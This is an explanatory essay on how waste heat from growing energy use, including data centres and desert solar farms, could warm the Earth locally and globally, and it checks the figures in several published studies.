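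Fossil fuels warm the Earth far more through the carbon dioxide they emit than through the heat of burning them. Within a few months, the carbon dioxide from a lump of coal has trapped more heat than the coal released, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. The greenhouse effect would become a problem for a fossil-fuelled economy long before waste heat did.

Power beamed from space also adds heat to the Earth, because a solar satellite collects light that would have missed the planet, and that energy becomes heat when people on the ground use it. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) puts solar satellites in the same category as fusion, since both could supply almost unlimited energy and both would warm the planet.

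Satellites would nevertheless cause less warming than reactors for the same electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so delivering 1 PW would add 3 PW of heat and about 4.4 °C of warming. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would release about as much heat. A solar satellite sheds most of its waste heat in orbit. If its receiving station lost 15% of the beam, delivering 1 PW would add about 1.2 PW of heat and 1.7 °C of warming. For the same warming, satellites could therefore deliver about 1.4 more doublings of power than reactors.

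### From heat stress to boiling oceans

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which stops working when the air is both hot and humid. Physiologists measure this combination with the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Long exposure to a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. Hein and Rudelle cite a 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, which found that some regions would start to cross this threshold at about 7 °C of global warming. Balbi and Lingam cite the same study for the claim that a 12 °C rise would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals.

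At 1.5 °C per petawatt, 7 °C corresponds to nearly 5 PW of added heat and 12 °C to about 8 PW. Ecosystems might fail with less warming. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a fast rise of around 6 °C is enough to collapse global biodiversity. About 4 PW of added heat would cause that much warming.

If the Earth were much hotter, the air over its oceans would contain so much water vapour that infrared from the surface couldn't escape directly to space. Only the upper layers of vapour would radiate to space, and their temperature would hardly change as the surface warmed. The planet's emission would therefore level off, at about 280 to 310 watts per square metre in most published calculations. If the Earth absorbed more than that, it could not balance its energy while it had liquid oceans. In this *runaway greenhouse*, it would keep heating until the oceans had boiled away and the surface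 was hot enough to glow.

The Earth now emits about 240 watts per square metre, so the margin is roughly 40 to 70 watts per square metre, or 20 to 36 PW of added heat. Reaching that from 20 TW would take 10 to 10.8 doublings. The true margin could be smaller, because a warmer and wetter planet has less ice and its air absorbs more sunlight. It could be larger, because dry regions such as subtropical deserts let more infrared escape than calculated for uniformly moist air. Clouds could raise or lower it.

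Before a runaway greenhouse, the Earth might enter a *moist greenhouse*, in which water vapour rises high enough for ultraviolet light to split it and for the hydrogen to escape. Balbi and Lingam estimate that this would start at an average temperature of 330 ± 10 K (about 57 °C). The oceans would take many millions of years to disappear this way, but the heat would kill nearly everyone long before then.

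The simple formula fails badly at these temperatures. It gives 88 PW as the added heat needed to warm the Earth to 330 K. With that much added heat, the planet would have to emit about 410 watts per square metre, well above what a moist atmosphere can radiate.

For people, 20 PW is far beyond any tolerable level. The runaway threshold matters mainly for a machine economy whose owners did not care about life on Earth. Before reaching that threshold, such an economy could double its waste heat about two more times than a civilisation that stopped at 5 PW.

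### What happens if growth never stops

Several authors have used these equations to calculate when waste heat would warm the Earth by a given amount, assuming that energy use keeps growing at a fixed rate for centuries. The calculations show that steady growth in energy use on Earth cannot continue for very long by historical standards. They are not forecasts, because world energy growth has slowed since the early 1970s and people would presumably change course as the heat became dangerous.

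The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson published the best-known of them in 2008 in the geophysics newspaper *Eos*. According to a *Boston Globe* article on Common Dreams (2009), he assumed that greenhouse gases would stop growing and that non-renewable energy use would follow historical trends and the United Nations' population projections. He found that waste heat would cause at least 3 °C of warming in roughly 300 years. For 10 °C, Balbi and Lingam quote 350 years from his paper and Tobis gives 450.

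Both periods are plausible, and the difference is probably due to the growth rate. If energy use starts at 15 TW and grows by 2% a year, the simple formula gives 3 °C of warming after 295 years and 10 °C after 357. If growth averages about 1.6%, reaching 10 °C takes 450 years. The close match at 2% suggests that Chaisson left out feedbacks. With feedbacks included, warming would reach 3 °C after about 250 years.

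Scientists who spoke to the *Globe* mostly questioned the paper's assumptions or relevance, rather than its physics. Flanner said the greenhouse effect was about a hundred times larger than the effect of waste heat, but agreed that waste heat would catch up in 200 years if non-renewable energy use kept growing at its current rate. Yangyang Liu, an atmospheric scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, thought energy use might level off and machines would become more efficient. John Merrill of the University of Rhode Island could not show that the estimates were wrong, but thought other problems needed attention much sooner. Chaisson himself conceded that waste heat was "not important now".

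Greater efficiency would only delay the warming if energy use kept growing. If engineers eliminated the waste that now takes two-thirds of the world's energy, the same services would need a third as much energy, which would put off any given temperature by about 110 years at 1% growth and 55 years at 2%. After that, heat would rise in step with the energy people used. A levelling-off in energy use would avoid the problem altogether, and Chaisson's calculation does not rule that out.

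Tom Murphy returned to the subject in *Nature Physics* in 2022. According to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, he started from 18 TW and assumed that energy use grows tenfold each century, or about 2.3% a year. In his calculation, the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. The simple formula gives the same answer, since an average of 100 °C takes about 220 PW of added heat, which this growth would produce after 409 years. But the formula again greatly overstates how much heat the planet can radiate through moist air. The added heat would pass the estimated runaway threshold after about 305 to 330 years, and the oceans would eventually boil. UC San Diego adds that Murphy considers the scenario unrealistic and does not offer it as a prediction.

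Hein and Rudelle estimate how large the world economy could become. They find that between 1960 and 2015 output grew as the 1.48th power of energy production, so output rose 2.8-fold with each doubling of energy. They extend this relationship centuries into the future and assume that growth would stop when warming reached 7 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. They attribute either 2 or 5 °C of that warming to greenhouse gases and leave the rest for waste heat. The table gives the largest possible economy as a multiple of its 2017 size, and the year in which 2% annual growth would reach it.

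| | Weak climate policy (5 °C from greenhouse gases, 23 TW of renewables) | Strong climate policy (2 °C, 114 TW of renewables) |
|---|---|---|
| No new energy source | 1.3 times, 2030 | 14 times, 2151 |
| Abundant fusion or space solar power | 1,784 times, 2395 | 7,003 times, 2464 |

The upper row depends on estimates of how much land people would spare for renewable energy. Even 114 TW is only about a fiftieth of what solar film on all land could produce, so we can learn little about physical limits from that row. In the lower row, weak climate policy reduces the maximum size of the economy by three-quarters, because warming from carbon dioxide and warming from waste heat count toward the same limit of a few degrees.

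The lower row is also too generous. Hein and Rudelle's heat model keeps the reflectivity of the surface and the air fixed, which makes the warming 0.66 °C per petawatt, close to the simple formula. Their best case includes 7.6 PW of added heat, which they expect to cause 5 °C of warming. With feedbacks, it would cause about 11 °C. Staying within 5 °C would allow only 3.4 PW and an economy about 2,100 times its 2017 size, which 2% growth would reach around 2404. They test higher sensitivities, but the highest is only about a third above their standard value. A threefold error in the size of the economy moves the date by just 60 years, which supports their broader claim that the limit is a few centuries away, provided that the link between output and energy holds.

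Balbi and Lingam consider alien civilisations as well as our own, because a species that overheats its planet within a few centuries would be hard to find. They start with world energy use in 1800, about 0.7 TW. If it grows by 1% a year, their formula gives 6 °C of warming after about 960 years and a moist greenhouse after nearly 1,200. They summarise this as a loss of habitability within about 1,000 years. Energy use has grown faster than that since 1800, and 1% annual growth from today's 20 TW would bring 6 °C of warming in about 620 years, or 530 with feedbacks.

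In their model, switching to sunlight delays the outcome but does not prevent it. They calculate that solar panels add, at best, 30% as much heat as other sources for the same power. At 1% growth, this delays the outcome by 120 years, and then the growing economy runs out of sunlight. A tenfold cut in waste heat would delay the outcome by 230 years.

They conclude that no civilisation on an Earth-like planet could use more than about 0.3 to 1 PW without making it uninhabitable, but this figure looks like a mistake. They get it from the difference in sunlight between the inner and outer edges of the *habitable zone*, the range of distances from a star at which a planet can have liquid water. For the sun, that difference is roughly 900 watts per square metre, for which their formula gives more than 400 PW. They probably mixed up units, because the formula gives their much lower result if the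 difference is expressed as a multiple of the sunlight reaching Earth instead of in watts per square metre. Even the larger figure is not a sound limit for Earth, because it assumes a planet that starts out at the cold outer edge of the zone.

*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) adds waste heat to a standard economic growth model, in which warming damages both output and productivity growth. In the main simulation, waste heat lowers output per person by 0.7% in 2100, 19% in 2200 and 98% in 2500, compared with an economy that suffers no such damage. Even if production never becomes less heat-intensive, the economy does not necessarily collapse, but it eventually stagnates. Curtis and Lugauer say their simulations "should not be interpreted as forecasts", partly because people in the model never change how much they save or invest as the damage mounts.

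Curtis and Lugauer's dates look much too early. Their simulation warms the planet by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, with energy use growing at about 1.5% a year. Starting from 20 TW, that growth would bring energy use to only about 60 TW by 2100. This is 0.12 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree even with feedbacks. The gap probably arises because they chose the strength of the heat term to make their equation return today's average temperature, rather than taking it from measured energy use. The model is more useful for showing how heat damage could slow growth before the planet became uninhabitable.

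### Waste heat from artificial intelligence

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) apply the argument to computing. They claim that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to absorb heat will become the main bottleneck within decades, ahead of data or money. They agree that running computers on sunlight or wind is safe, but worry about fossil and nuclear power.

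Their essay never gives a value for the limit, which appears in the equations only as a symbol, and its graphs of energy use approaching the limit are sketches. The world's data centres draw perhaps 60 gigawatts, or about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Their power use would have to double 14 times to reach a petawatt. That could happen within decades if it doubled every year or two, but the essay offers no evidence on whether anyone could build power stations that fast.

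The Earth emits about 240 watts per square metre and could emit at least 280 if its surface were much hotter, so Zhu and Zhu are wrong to write that its "existing heat outlet is already performing near maximum capacity". Their warning that ecosystems can change abruptly instead of degrading steadily is more reasonable, since the warming table above assumes no such tipping points. But they give no reason to expect one at any particular level of waste heat.

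The essay's remedy is to have AI cut waste elsewhere in the economy, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships, and to use the savings for more computing. In its example, one joule of computing prevents ten joules of other heat. Even at that rate, 2 TW of computing would eliminate all 20 TW of today's energy use, leaving nothing more to save. Zhu and Zhu accept that computing could outgrow the savings, so they propose keeping total heat at or below its present level. That would rule out even one doubling from 20 TW, a doubling that would eventually warm the planet by about 0.03 °C.

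## Heat where industry is concentrated

The figure of 1.5 °C of warming per petawatt is a global average. Industry clusters in cities, ports and industrial zones, so these places would warm first, and by much more. A large factory district could become too hot to live in while the global average had hardly changed.

### How a hot site loses heat

A warm surface radiates infrared and heats the air that touches it, which then rises or blows away. In a light breeze, an outdoor surface sheds at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, according to Andy Masley, a blogger who uses the figure to criticise research on data centres. Evaporation also cools wet ground and plants. A field that evaporates 4 millimetres of water a day loses about 110 watts per square metre this way, and paving it ends that cooling. The loss of evaporation, dark roofs and concrete that stores the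 day's warmth are the main causes of the *urban heat island*, the temperature difference between a city and the surrounding countryside.

Most of the heat ends up in the air just above the site, so the local temperature depends on how quickly the wind replaces that air. A simple estimate for air that has crossed a heated area is

warming = qL / (cuh).

Here q is the heat released per square metre, L is the length of the heated area along the wind, u is the wind speed and h is the depth of the air layer the heat mixes into. The heat capacity of air, c, is about 1,200 joules per cubic metre per degree.

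Local warming depends on the size of the heated area as well as on its power density. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a district 1 kilometre long that releases 100 watts per square metre warms the air by 0.2 °C if the heat mixes into the lowest 100 metres. If the district is 100 kilometres long, the heat has time to mix through perhaps 1,000 metres, but the air still warms by 1.7 °C. These estimates are crude, and on still nights, when the mixed layer is shallow, the warming can be many times greater.

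### Heat densities today

*Study: Data center growth could worsen Phoenix heat* cites David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University who measures urban heat, as saying that cars and buildings release 10 to 100 watts of heat per square metre, depending on how dense the city is. Sailor told Construction Dive that a good-sized data centre releases 2,000 to 6,000 watts per square metre. He estimates that a 30-megawatt data centre gives off as much heat as 25,000 to 35,000 homes but takes up the space of about 20 homes.

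Heavy industry falls between the two. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes about 21 gigajoules of energy, and a large steelworks occupies very roughly one square kilometre for each million tonnes it makes a year. It therefore uses about 670 watts per square metre.

Sailor compares these densities with midday summer sunlight, about 1,000 watts per square metre. A data centre runs day and night, so the yearly average is a fairer comparison, and the table uses the average over land, 184 watts per square metre.

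| Place | Heat released (W/m²) | Relative to average sunlight on land |
|---|---|---|
| Continental United States | 0.39 | 0.2% |
| Western Europe | 0.68 | 0.4% |
| Japan | 2.1 | 1% |
| Netherlands | 4.2 | 2% |
| Cities | 10 to 100 | 5 to 54% |
| Large steelworks | about 670 | 3.6 times |
| Central Tokyo, early on a winter morning | 1,590 | 9 times |
| Large data centre | 2,000 to 6,000 | 11 to 33 times |

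The national and regional figures come from slides that Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) presented on their climate modelling. The Tokyo figure is a peak that *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming* (Zhang, Cai and Hu, 2013) quotes from earlier work.

### Regional warming in climate models

Few researchers have put human heat into a global climate model. *Seasonal Climatic Effects and Feedbacks* (2018) could cite only three such studies.

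In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, Flanner (2009) divided each country's non-renewable energy use according to where people live and added the heat to the lowest layer of air in a global climate model. Present-day heat caused significant warming only in grid cells that released more than 3 watts per square metre. It had no clear effect over the United States and western Europe as a whole, even though it reaches up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide there, according to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*.

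Flanner also ran a scenario for 2100 in which the heat averages 0.19 watts per square metre over the globe, or about 97 TW. An economy releasing that much heat would be only 2.3 doublings larger than today's. In the simulation, whole continental regions warmed by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. With the climate sensitivity used earlier, the same heat would raise the global average by 0.14 °C, so the industrial regions warmed three to six times as much as the planet would.

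Zhang and colleagues found effects from much less heat, and in unexpected places. They selected the 86 points on their model's grid where energy use exceeded 0.4 watts per square metre, all in North America, Europe and East Asia. These points covered 1.3% of the Earth's surface and used 6.67 TW. Zhang and colleagues added that heat to the lowest 130 metres of air in five simulations of 100 years each, and compared the results with a simulation without the added heat. The annual global average temperature changed by less than 0.01 °C. In winter, however, parts of northern Asia warmed by up to 1 °C and the Canadian Prairies by up to 0.8 °C, while western Europe cooled.

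Much of this warming occurred far from the cities that released the heat. In the model, the heat shifted the winter jet stream towards the equator and changed the pressure pattern, so that winds from the south carried more warm air into Russia. Cai told Science News in *Human-made waste heat warms climate* that the altered winds, rather than the heat itself, caused the temperature changes.

This result warrants caution because it comes from a single model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that another might behave differently. They also held sea temperatures at observed values, so the global average temperature could hardly have risen however much heat they added. They put the added heat at 0.05 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, but 6.67 TW comes to only 0.013. The larger figure may be only an error in the text, but if the model used it, the model received about four times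 too much heat.

Zhang and colleagues' real-world evidence is that their simulated pattern resembles observed warming that other climate models had failed to explain. The correlation between the two maps is 0.52 in winter and 0.60 in autumn, but only 0.11 in spring and 0.22 in summer. Natural variation could produce such a partial match. Flanner's simulations showed no continental effect from present-day heat, but they were shorter and might have missed a change that Zhang and colleagues needed hundreds of simulated years to separate from ordinary weather.

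Whoever is right about the effect of today's waste heat, a petawatt would be a far larger disturbance. Zhang and colleagues note that winds and currents carry about 5 PW of heat past latitude 43° towards the pole, and that human energy use in 2006 was 0.3% of this. A petawatt would be 20%. Releasing that much heat in a few industrial belts would very likely change the world's weather patterns.

### Measurements around data centres

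Data centres are the best place to look for local warming because they release so much heat in one spot. Sailor and two colleagues made the first direct measurements of air temperature upwind and downwind of data centres, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four sites of 36 to 169 megawatts in the Phoenix area. The rooftop coolers blew out air 8 to 14 °C hotter than the surroundings.

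Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026) quotes the journal paper's finding that downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than upwind air, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The team could detect the difference up to 500 metres away. These numbers are physically reasonable, since 169 megawatts would warm a stream of air 500 metres wide and 100 metres deep, moving at 3 metres per second, by 0.9 °C. But the team made only five drives, so the averages could change a good deal with more data.

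*The data heat island effect*, a 2026 preprint by Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, claims a much larger effect. It uses NASA satellite records of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 for more than 6,000 data centres outside dense cities, and compares the temperature when each one opened with the average over the preceding years. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average and 9.1 °C warmer at most, with some warming reported as far as 10 kilometres away. The preprint estimates that 343 million people live within that distance.

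Masley argues that the satellites mostly detected new buildings. Land surface temperature includes the temperature of roofs and car parks, which on a sunny day can be 20 °C or more hotter than grass. Each pixel is about 500 metres across. If a tenth of it changes from grass to roofs and paving that are 20 °C hotter, its average temperature rises by 2 °C without any heat from servers. Marinoni and colleagues do not describe a comparison with warehouses or other new buildings, which could have separated the effect of server heat from that of new roofs and paving.

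Masley also checks whether a data centre releases enough heat to explain the warming that Marinoni and colleagues report, which is 1.5 °C within 1.6 kilometres. If a 100-megawatt data centre put all its heat into the ground over that area, it would supply 12.5 watts per square metre, enough for about 1 °C of warming at the rate of heat loss he uses. He expects the true contribution to be 0.02 to 0.05 °C, because most of the heat rises and blows away.

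He admits he is puzzled that the temperature jumps in the month a data centre opens, since construction should warm a site gradually. But waste heat doesn't explain the jump any better, because operators usually fill a building with servers over months or years.

Marinoni and colleagues also suggest that data centres could help explain an anomalous warming of about 2 °C in the Spanish region of Aragón. If each degree of warming takes 10 watts per square metre, warming Aragón's 47,700 square kilometres by 2 °C would take about 950 gigawatts, roughly 16 times the power used by all the world's data centres.

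Another study seems to support the critics, though only second-hand accounts of it are easy to find. Eastman (2026) writes in *New Study Pours Cold Water on Data Center 'Heat Island' Fears* that researchers found little evidence of widespread surface warming from waste heat around data-centre clusters near Tokyo. The climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? (2026) adds that such large regional warming would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release. Both outlets have political leanings, but the arithmetic agrees with Masley's.

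The evidence is therefore much stronger for air warming of around 1 °C within a few hundred metres than for 2 °C over several kilometres. Clusters of data centres could cause more warming. *Spatially concentrated heat emissions from data centers lead to localized urban warming*, by Hu, Shehabi and colleagues, maps the heat from California's data centres, about 5.6 gigawatts in all, onto squares 4 kilometres wide. About 160,000 people live in squares where data centres alone release more than 20 watts per square metre, as much as a typical city does.

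### Cooling water

Operators can keep heat out of the local air by putting it into water. One gigawatt of heat warms a river by 239 °C divided by the river's flow in cubic metres per second. It would warm the lower Rhine, which flows at about 2,200 cubic metres per second, by 0.1 °C, and the Thames where it reaches London, which flows at about 65, by almost 4 °C. Fish suffer at rises well below 4 °C because warmer water holds less oxygen, and European regulators have commonly limited the rise to 3 °C or less. French nuclear plants already have to cut output in some hot summers to keep rivers cool enough.

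Rivers could absorb little of a robot economy's waste heat. The world's rivers together carry about 1.2 million cubic metres of water per second, and warming all of it by 3 °C would absorb 15 TW, less than the power people use now. Rivers cool again as they flow, so several plants can share one, but that would not raise the total to a petawatt.

The sea can absorb more heat. A coastal plant that sheds a gigawatt of heat and warms its cooling water by 10 °C has to pump 24 cubic metres per second. The sea surface loses very roughly 40 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so if the warm water stayed near the surface, it could keep about 25 square kilometres of sea 1 °C warmer. Corals can bleach after about a month at 1 °C above their normal summer maximum. For 1 PW of heat, the area warmed by 1 °C would be 25 million square kilometres, or 7% of the ocean.

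Cooling towers use much less water than plants that pump it from a river or the sea, but they evaporate it. Each kilogram evaporated carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so removing a gigawatt of heat takes around 0.4 cubic metres of water per second, or 35,000 tonnes a day. Removing 1 PW would take about 13,000 cubic kilometres a year, which is a third of the flow of all rivers and roughly three times as much fresh water as people now withdraw for all purposes. Towers on the coast could evaporate seawater instead, if their operators could dispose of the salt.

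*Dry cooling* uses no water. Fans blow air over pipes that contain the hot fluid, as in a car radiator. Many data centres in Phoenix work this way because water is scarce there. Removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 83,000 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C. Dry cooling also can't cool anything below the temperature of the air, so steam power stations lose some output on hot days. Furnaces and computer chips that tolerate warm coolant are less affected.

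At petawatt scale, most inland industry would need dry cooling, which puts all the heat back into the air around the site.

### A petawatt on one percent of the land

If industry used 1 PW on 1% of the world's land, about 1.5 million square kilometres, its power density would be 670 watts per square metre. That is 3.6 times the average sunlight on land and about the power density of a steelworks. A single block of that area would be 1,200 kilometres across, nearly the size of Mongolia.

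The block would be too hot for anyone to live in. Even if the heat mixed through the lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere and the wind averaged 10 metres per second, air would warm by about 11 °C as it crossed the block. Shallower mixing or weaker winds would make the warming near the ground several times greater.

Breaking the block into smaller sites would help a great deal. The next table shows how much heat a site could release if people accepted 2 °C of local warming. It uses the formula above with a wind of 5 metres per second.

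| Width of each site | Depth of mixed air | Heat density for 2 °C | Sites needed for 1 PW | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 100 m | 1,200 W/m² | 830,000 | 0.6% |
| 10 km | 300 m | 360 W/m² | 28,000 | 2% |
| 100 km | 1 km | 120 W/m² | 830 | 6% |
| 1,000 km | 2 km | 24 W/m² | 42 | 28% |

The mixing depths are rough guesses, and the sites have to be far enough apart for the air to recover between them, which becomes difficult with hundreds of thousands of sites. Spread evenly over all land, 1 PW is 6.7 watts per square metre, which is more than the Netherlands releases today and over twice the level at which Flanner's model showed significant local warming.

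The power source affects how hard it is to spread the heat. At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels producing 1 PW would cover 25 million square kilometres, or 17% of the land. Factories scattered among the panels would release heat close to where the panels collected the energy, so they would add little to the local total. Sending the power to factories on 1% of the land would cool the panel fields and overheat the factory belt, even though the planet received no extra heat. Fusion plants need far less land, so their owners could build them in dense clusters, and local heating might be the main reason to spread them out.

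Robots can work in places too hot for people, so a robot economy might accept 10 °C of local warming in an empty desert. But the wind would carry the heat beyond the desert. Once the warming reached the limit that neighbours would tolerate, each further doubling of industrial power would need about twice as much land. With sites 100 kilometres wide, going from 1 to 4 PW would raise industry's share of land from 6% to 22%.

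## What happens to the climate when deserts are covered with solar panels

Solar panels in a desert make the Earth absorb more energy, because pale sand reflects about a third of the light that falls on it and a panel reflects less than a tenth. Panels on dark ground add little heat, but in the brightest deserts they add roughly one watt of heat for each watt of electricity, about a third of what a nuclear plant adds per watt.

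### Where the sunlight goes

Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on Saharan sand with an albedo of 0.35. The sand reflects 35 watts and turns 65 into heat. A panel on the same spot might reflect 8 watts and convert 20 into electricity, which leaves 72 watts of heat in the panel and the air around it, 7 more than the sand produced. The electricity also becomes heat where it is used, so the Earth absorbs 92 watts instead of 65.

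The extra 27 watts are the price of 20 watts of power. In general,

added heat per delivered watt = (albedo of the ground − albedo of the panel) / share of sunlight delivered,

which in this case is (0.35 − 0.08) / 0.20 = 1.35 watts. Gaps between rows of panels make little difference to the result because they reduce the added heat and the power in the same proportion.

Climate modellers often use a panel's *effective albedo*, the share of sunlight it reflects or converts to electricity instead of turning to heat on the spot. This is a good guide to local temperature. The panel above has an effective albedo of 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, so it warms sand with an albedo of 0.35 but cools ground with an albedo of 0.25. A panel that converted 30% would have an effective albedo of 0.38 and would cool even the Sahara.

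For the planet as a whole, effective albedo is misleading because it treats electricity as if it were light reflected to space. The electricity later becomes heat, so effective albedo leaves out one watt of heat for each watt delivered. This omission makes the 20% panel appear to add only 0.35 watts of heat per delivered watt, and the 30% panel appear to cool the Earth.

Balbi and Lingam count the heat released when the electricity is used, but they assume that a panel turns all the light it absorbs into electricity. For the Saharan example, their formula gives 0.29 watts of added heat per watt of electricity. A real panel converts only 20 of the 92 watts it absorbs, which raises the figure to 1.35 watts.

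They also use the albedo of the whole Earth, 0.3. In their limiting case, panels cover the entire planet, which then absorbs all of the 102 watts per square metre it now reflects. But clouds and air reflect about 75 of those watts before the light reaches the ground. Even perfectly black panels could add at most the other 27 watts per square metre, or about 14 PW over the whole Earth.

### Checking the inputs

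An albedo of 0.35 is reasonable for the Sahara and Arabia but too high for most other deserts. *Evaluation of MODIS-derived estimates of the albedo over the Atacama Desert* uses NASA satellite data from 2011 to 2020. It gives averages above 0.35 for those two regions and a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for central Australia, the Gobi, southern California and the Atacama. On ground with an albedo of 0.25, the added heat falls to 0.85 watts per delivered watt.

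The share of sunlight delivered as electricity is harder to estimate. Binder's film would convert 20% after outdoor losses, but a factory that ran day and night on iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line would receive only about 13%. The added heat would then be 2.0 watts for each watt the factory used. The batteries and the line lose some of the electricity without changing how much sunlight the Earth absorbs, so they raise the added heat per watt used.

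Old panels do much worse. Stern, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies*, studied a solar field in the Arava valley in southern Israel, where the bare desert has an albedo of 0.38. They could not measure the field's albedo directly, so they estimated it at 0.17 from drone photographs of the panels, sunlit soil and shaded soil. The field converted only 5.8% of the sunlight into electricity, because the panels covered less than half of the ground and were just 12% efficient.

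These figures imply 3.6 watts of added heat per delivered watt, more than a nuclear plant adds. The true value is probably closer to 3, since the albedo calculation seems to leave out the roads and buildings that take up 16% of the site. In the same bright desert, a modern panel that turned 20% of the sunlight into delivered electricity would add about 1.5 watts of heat per delivered watt.

Stern and colleagues also estimate the extra heat at the site at 66 watts per square metre, which looks too high. They seem to have added the electricity that leaves the field instead of subtracting it. Subtracting it gives 37 watts per square metre. The error does not affect their global results.

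The formula needs one more correction, because some of the light that sand reflects never reaches space. Water vapour and dust absorb part of it, and the air scatters another part back down. In clear desert air perhaps 80% escapes, and only that part adds heat when a panel absorbs the light instead. This lowers the figure for the Sahara from 1.35 watts to about 1.1.

The table shows the same correction for other kinds of ground and compares panels with other energy sources. Its figures are based on panels that reflect 8% of the light and deliver 20% as electricity, and on eventual warming of about 1.5 °C for each petawatt of added heat.

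| Source | Albedo of the ground | Added heat per delivered watt | Eventual warming from delivering 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and hydropower | | 0 W | 0 °C |
| Panels on the sea | 0.06 | about 0 W | about 0 °C |
| Panels replacing forest | 0.12 | 0.2 W | 0.2 °C |
| Panels on grass or farmland | 0.20 | 0.5 W | 0.7 °C |
| Panels on a moderately bright desert | 0.25 | 0.7 W | 1.0 °C |
| Panels on the Sahara or Arabia | 0.35 | 1.1 W | 1.6 °C |
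| Solar satellites | | 1.2 W | 1.7 °C |
| Coal, ignoring its carbon dioxide | | 2.5 W | 3.7 °C |
| Fission, or fusion with steam turbines | | 3 W | 4.4 °C |

For the same warming, panels in the Sahara could deliver about 2.8 times as much power as reactors (1.5 more doublings). Panels on darker ground could deliver even more, but panels tend to add the most heat on the land with the fewest other uses.

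### Measurements at solar farms

Satellites can detect that solar farms darken the ground. Fan and Huang (2020), in *Satellite-observed changes of surface spectral reflectances due to solar farming*, found that one solar farm in the south-western United States reflected 20 to 25% less light than the ground had before. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms on albedo*, found an average drop in albedo of only 0.016 ± 0.009 across 116 large farms worldwide.

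At a site that receives 190 watts of sunlight per square metre, a 0.016 drop in albedo means the ground and panels absorb about 3 more watts per square metre. American tracking farms produced around 11 watts per square metre in 2019, so existing farms may add only about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity they deliver. Most of these farms stand on farmland, grass or scrub rather than pale sand. The satellite pixels may also include some land outside the fences, which would make the change look smaller than it is.

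Temperature measurements are harder to reconcile. Barron-Gafford, Minor and colleagues (2016), in *The Photovoltaic Heat Island Effect*, measured air temperatures over a solar plant and nearby wildland. The air over the plant was 3 to 4 °C warmer, according to the University of Maryland's *Temperature rise has direct implications for local ecosystems*, though the difference faded with distance. Stern and colleagues found no significant difference in air or surface temperature between their field and the adjacent desert. Xu and colleagues found that solar farms cooled the land surface.

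Part of the explanation may be that panels lose heat to the wind more easily than flat sand, since air can reach both sides. In the solar field Stern and colleagues studied, the midday surface temperature in summer was about 49.5 °C with or without panels, but the field passed 358 watts per square metre into the air and the bare desert only 199. A satellite measuring surface temperature would not detect that extra heat, and a thermometer close to the panels might or might not, depending on the wind. Local temperature is therefore a poor measure of how much heat panels add to the planet.

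### Simulations with too little heat and too much cooling

Only climate models can show what would happen if solar panels covered millions of square kilometres. Aixue Hu of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and his colleagues ran one of the first global simulations, in *Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016). They assumed a future with low greenhouse gas emissions and panels across the world's deserts and cities.

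The Cullman Times' *Surprising study finds that solar energy can also cause climate change* (2015) describes three climate simulations. In the first, the panels removed energy from the ground and none of it was turned back into heat. The deserts cooled by 2 °C and got 20% less rain, and the planet cooled by 0.34 °C. The second simulation included the heat released where people used the power, mainly in cities, and the planet warmed by 0.09 °C. Cities warmed by more than 1 °C, according to Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015). In the third, far fewer panels, still enough to meet the world's electricity demand in 2100, cooled the planet by only 0.04 °C.

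The difference between the first two runs shows the size of the mistake with effective albedo. Leaving out the heat released when the electricity is used turned a slight warming into a cooling of a third of a degree. The Cullman Times makes the same mistake when it explains the cooling by saying that the Earth does not absorb the radiation that panels take in. Some of that radiation heats the panels directly, and the rest becomes heat when somebody uses the electricity.

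Hu's simulation also seems to have assumed very efficient panels. Panels cool a desert only if their effective albedo is higher than the ground's, which on Saharan sand requires them to convert nearly 30% of the light. In the second run, the returned heat changed the result by 0.43 °C, leaving 0.09 °C of net warming. If all the power came back as heat, the panels added only about 0.2 watts per watt delivered. This is far below the table's figure for bright sand, so the simulation probably understates the global warming from today's panels.

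### A greener Sahara

In later simulations, solar panels make the desert both warmer and wetter. Li, Kalnay and colleagues (2018), in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara*, simulated covering the whole desert with solar panels and wind turbines. Local temperature rose and rainfall more than doubled, with the largest effect in the Sahel, the dry belt of grassland along the Sahara's southern edge.

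The rain comes from a feedback. A darker surface warms the air above it, which rises and draws in moist air from the south and the Atlantic. Some of that moisture falls as rain, and plants grow. Plants are darker than sand, so the surface absorbs still more sunlight and draws in more moist air. The American meteorologist Jule Charney described the reverse process in 1975, in which overgrazing exposes bright soil and dries out the Sahel. A greening similar to the simulated one happened naturally several thousand years ago, when lakes and grassland covered much of the Sahara.

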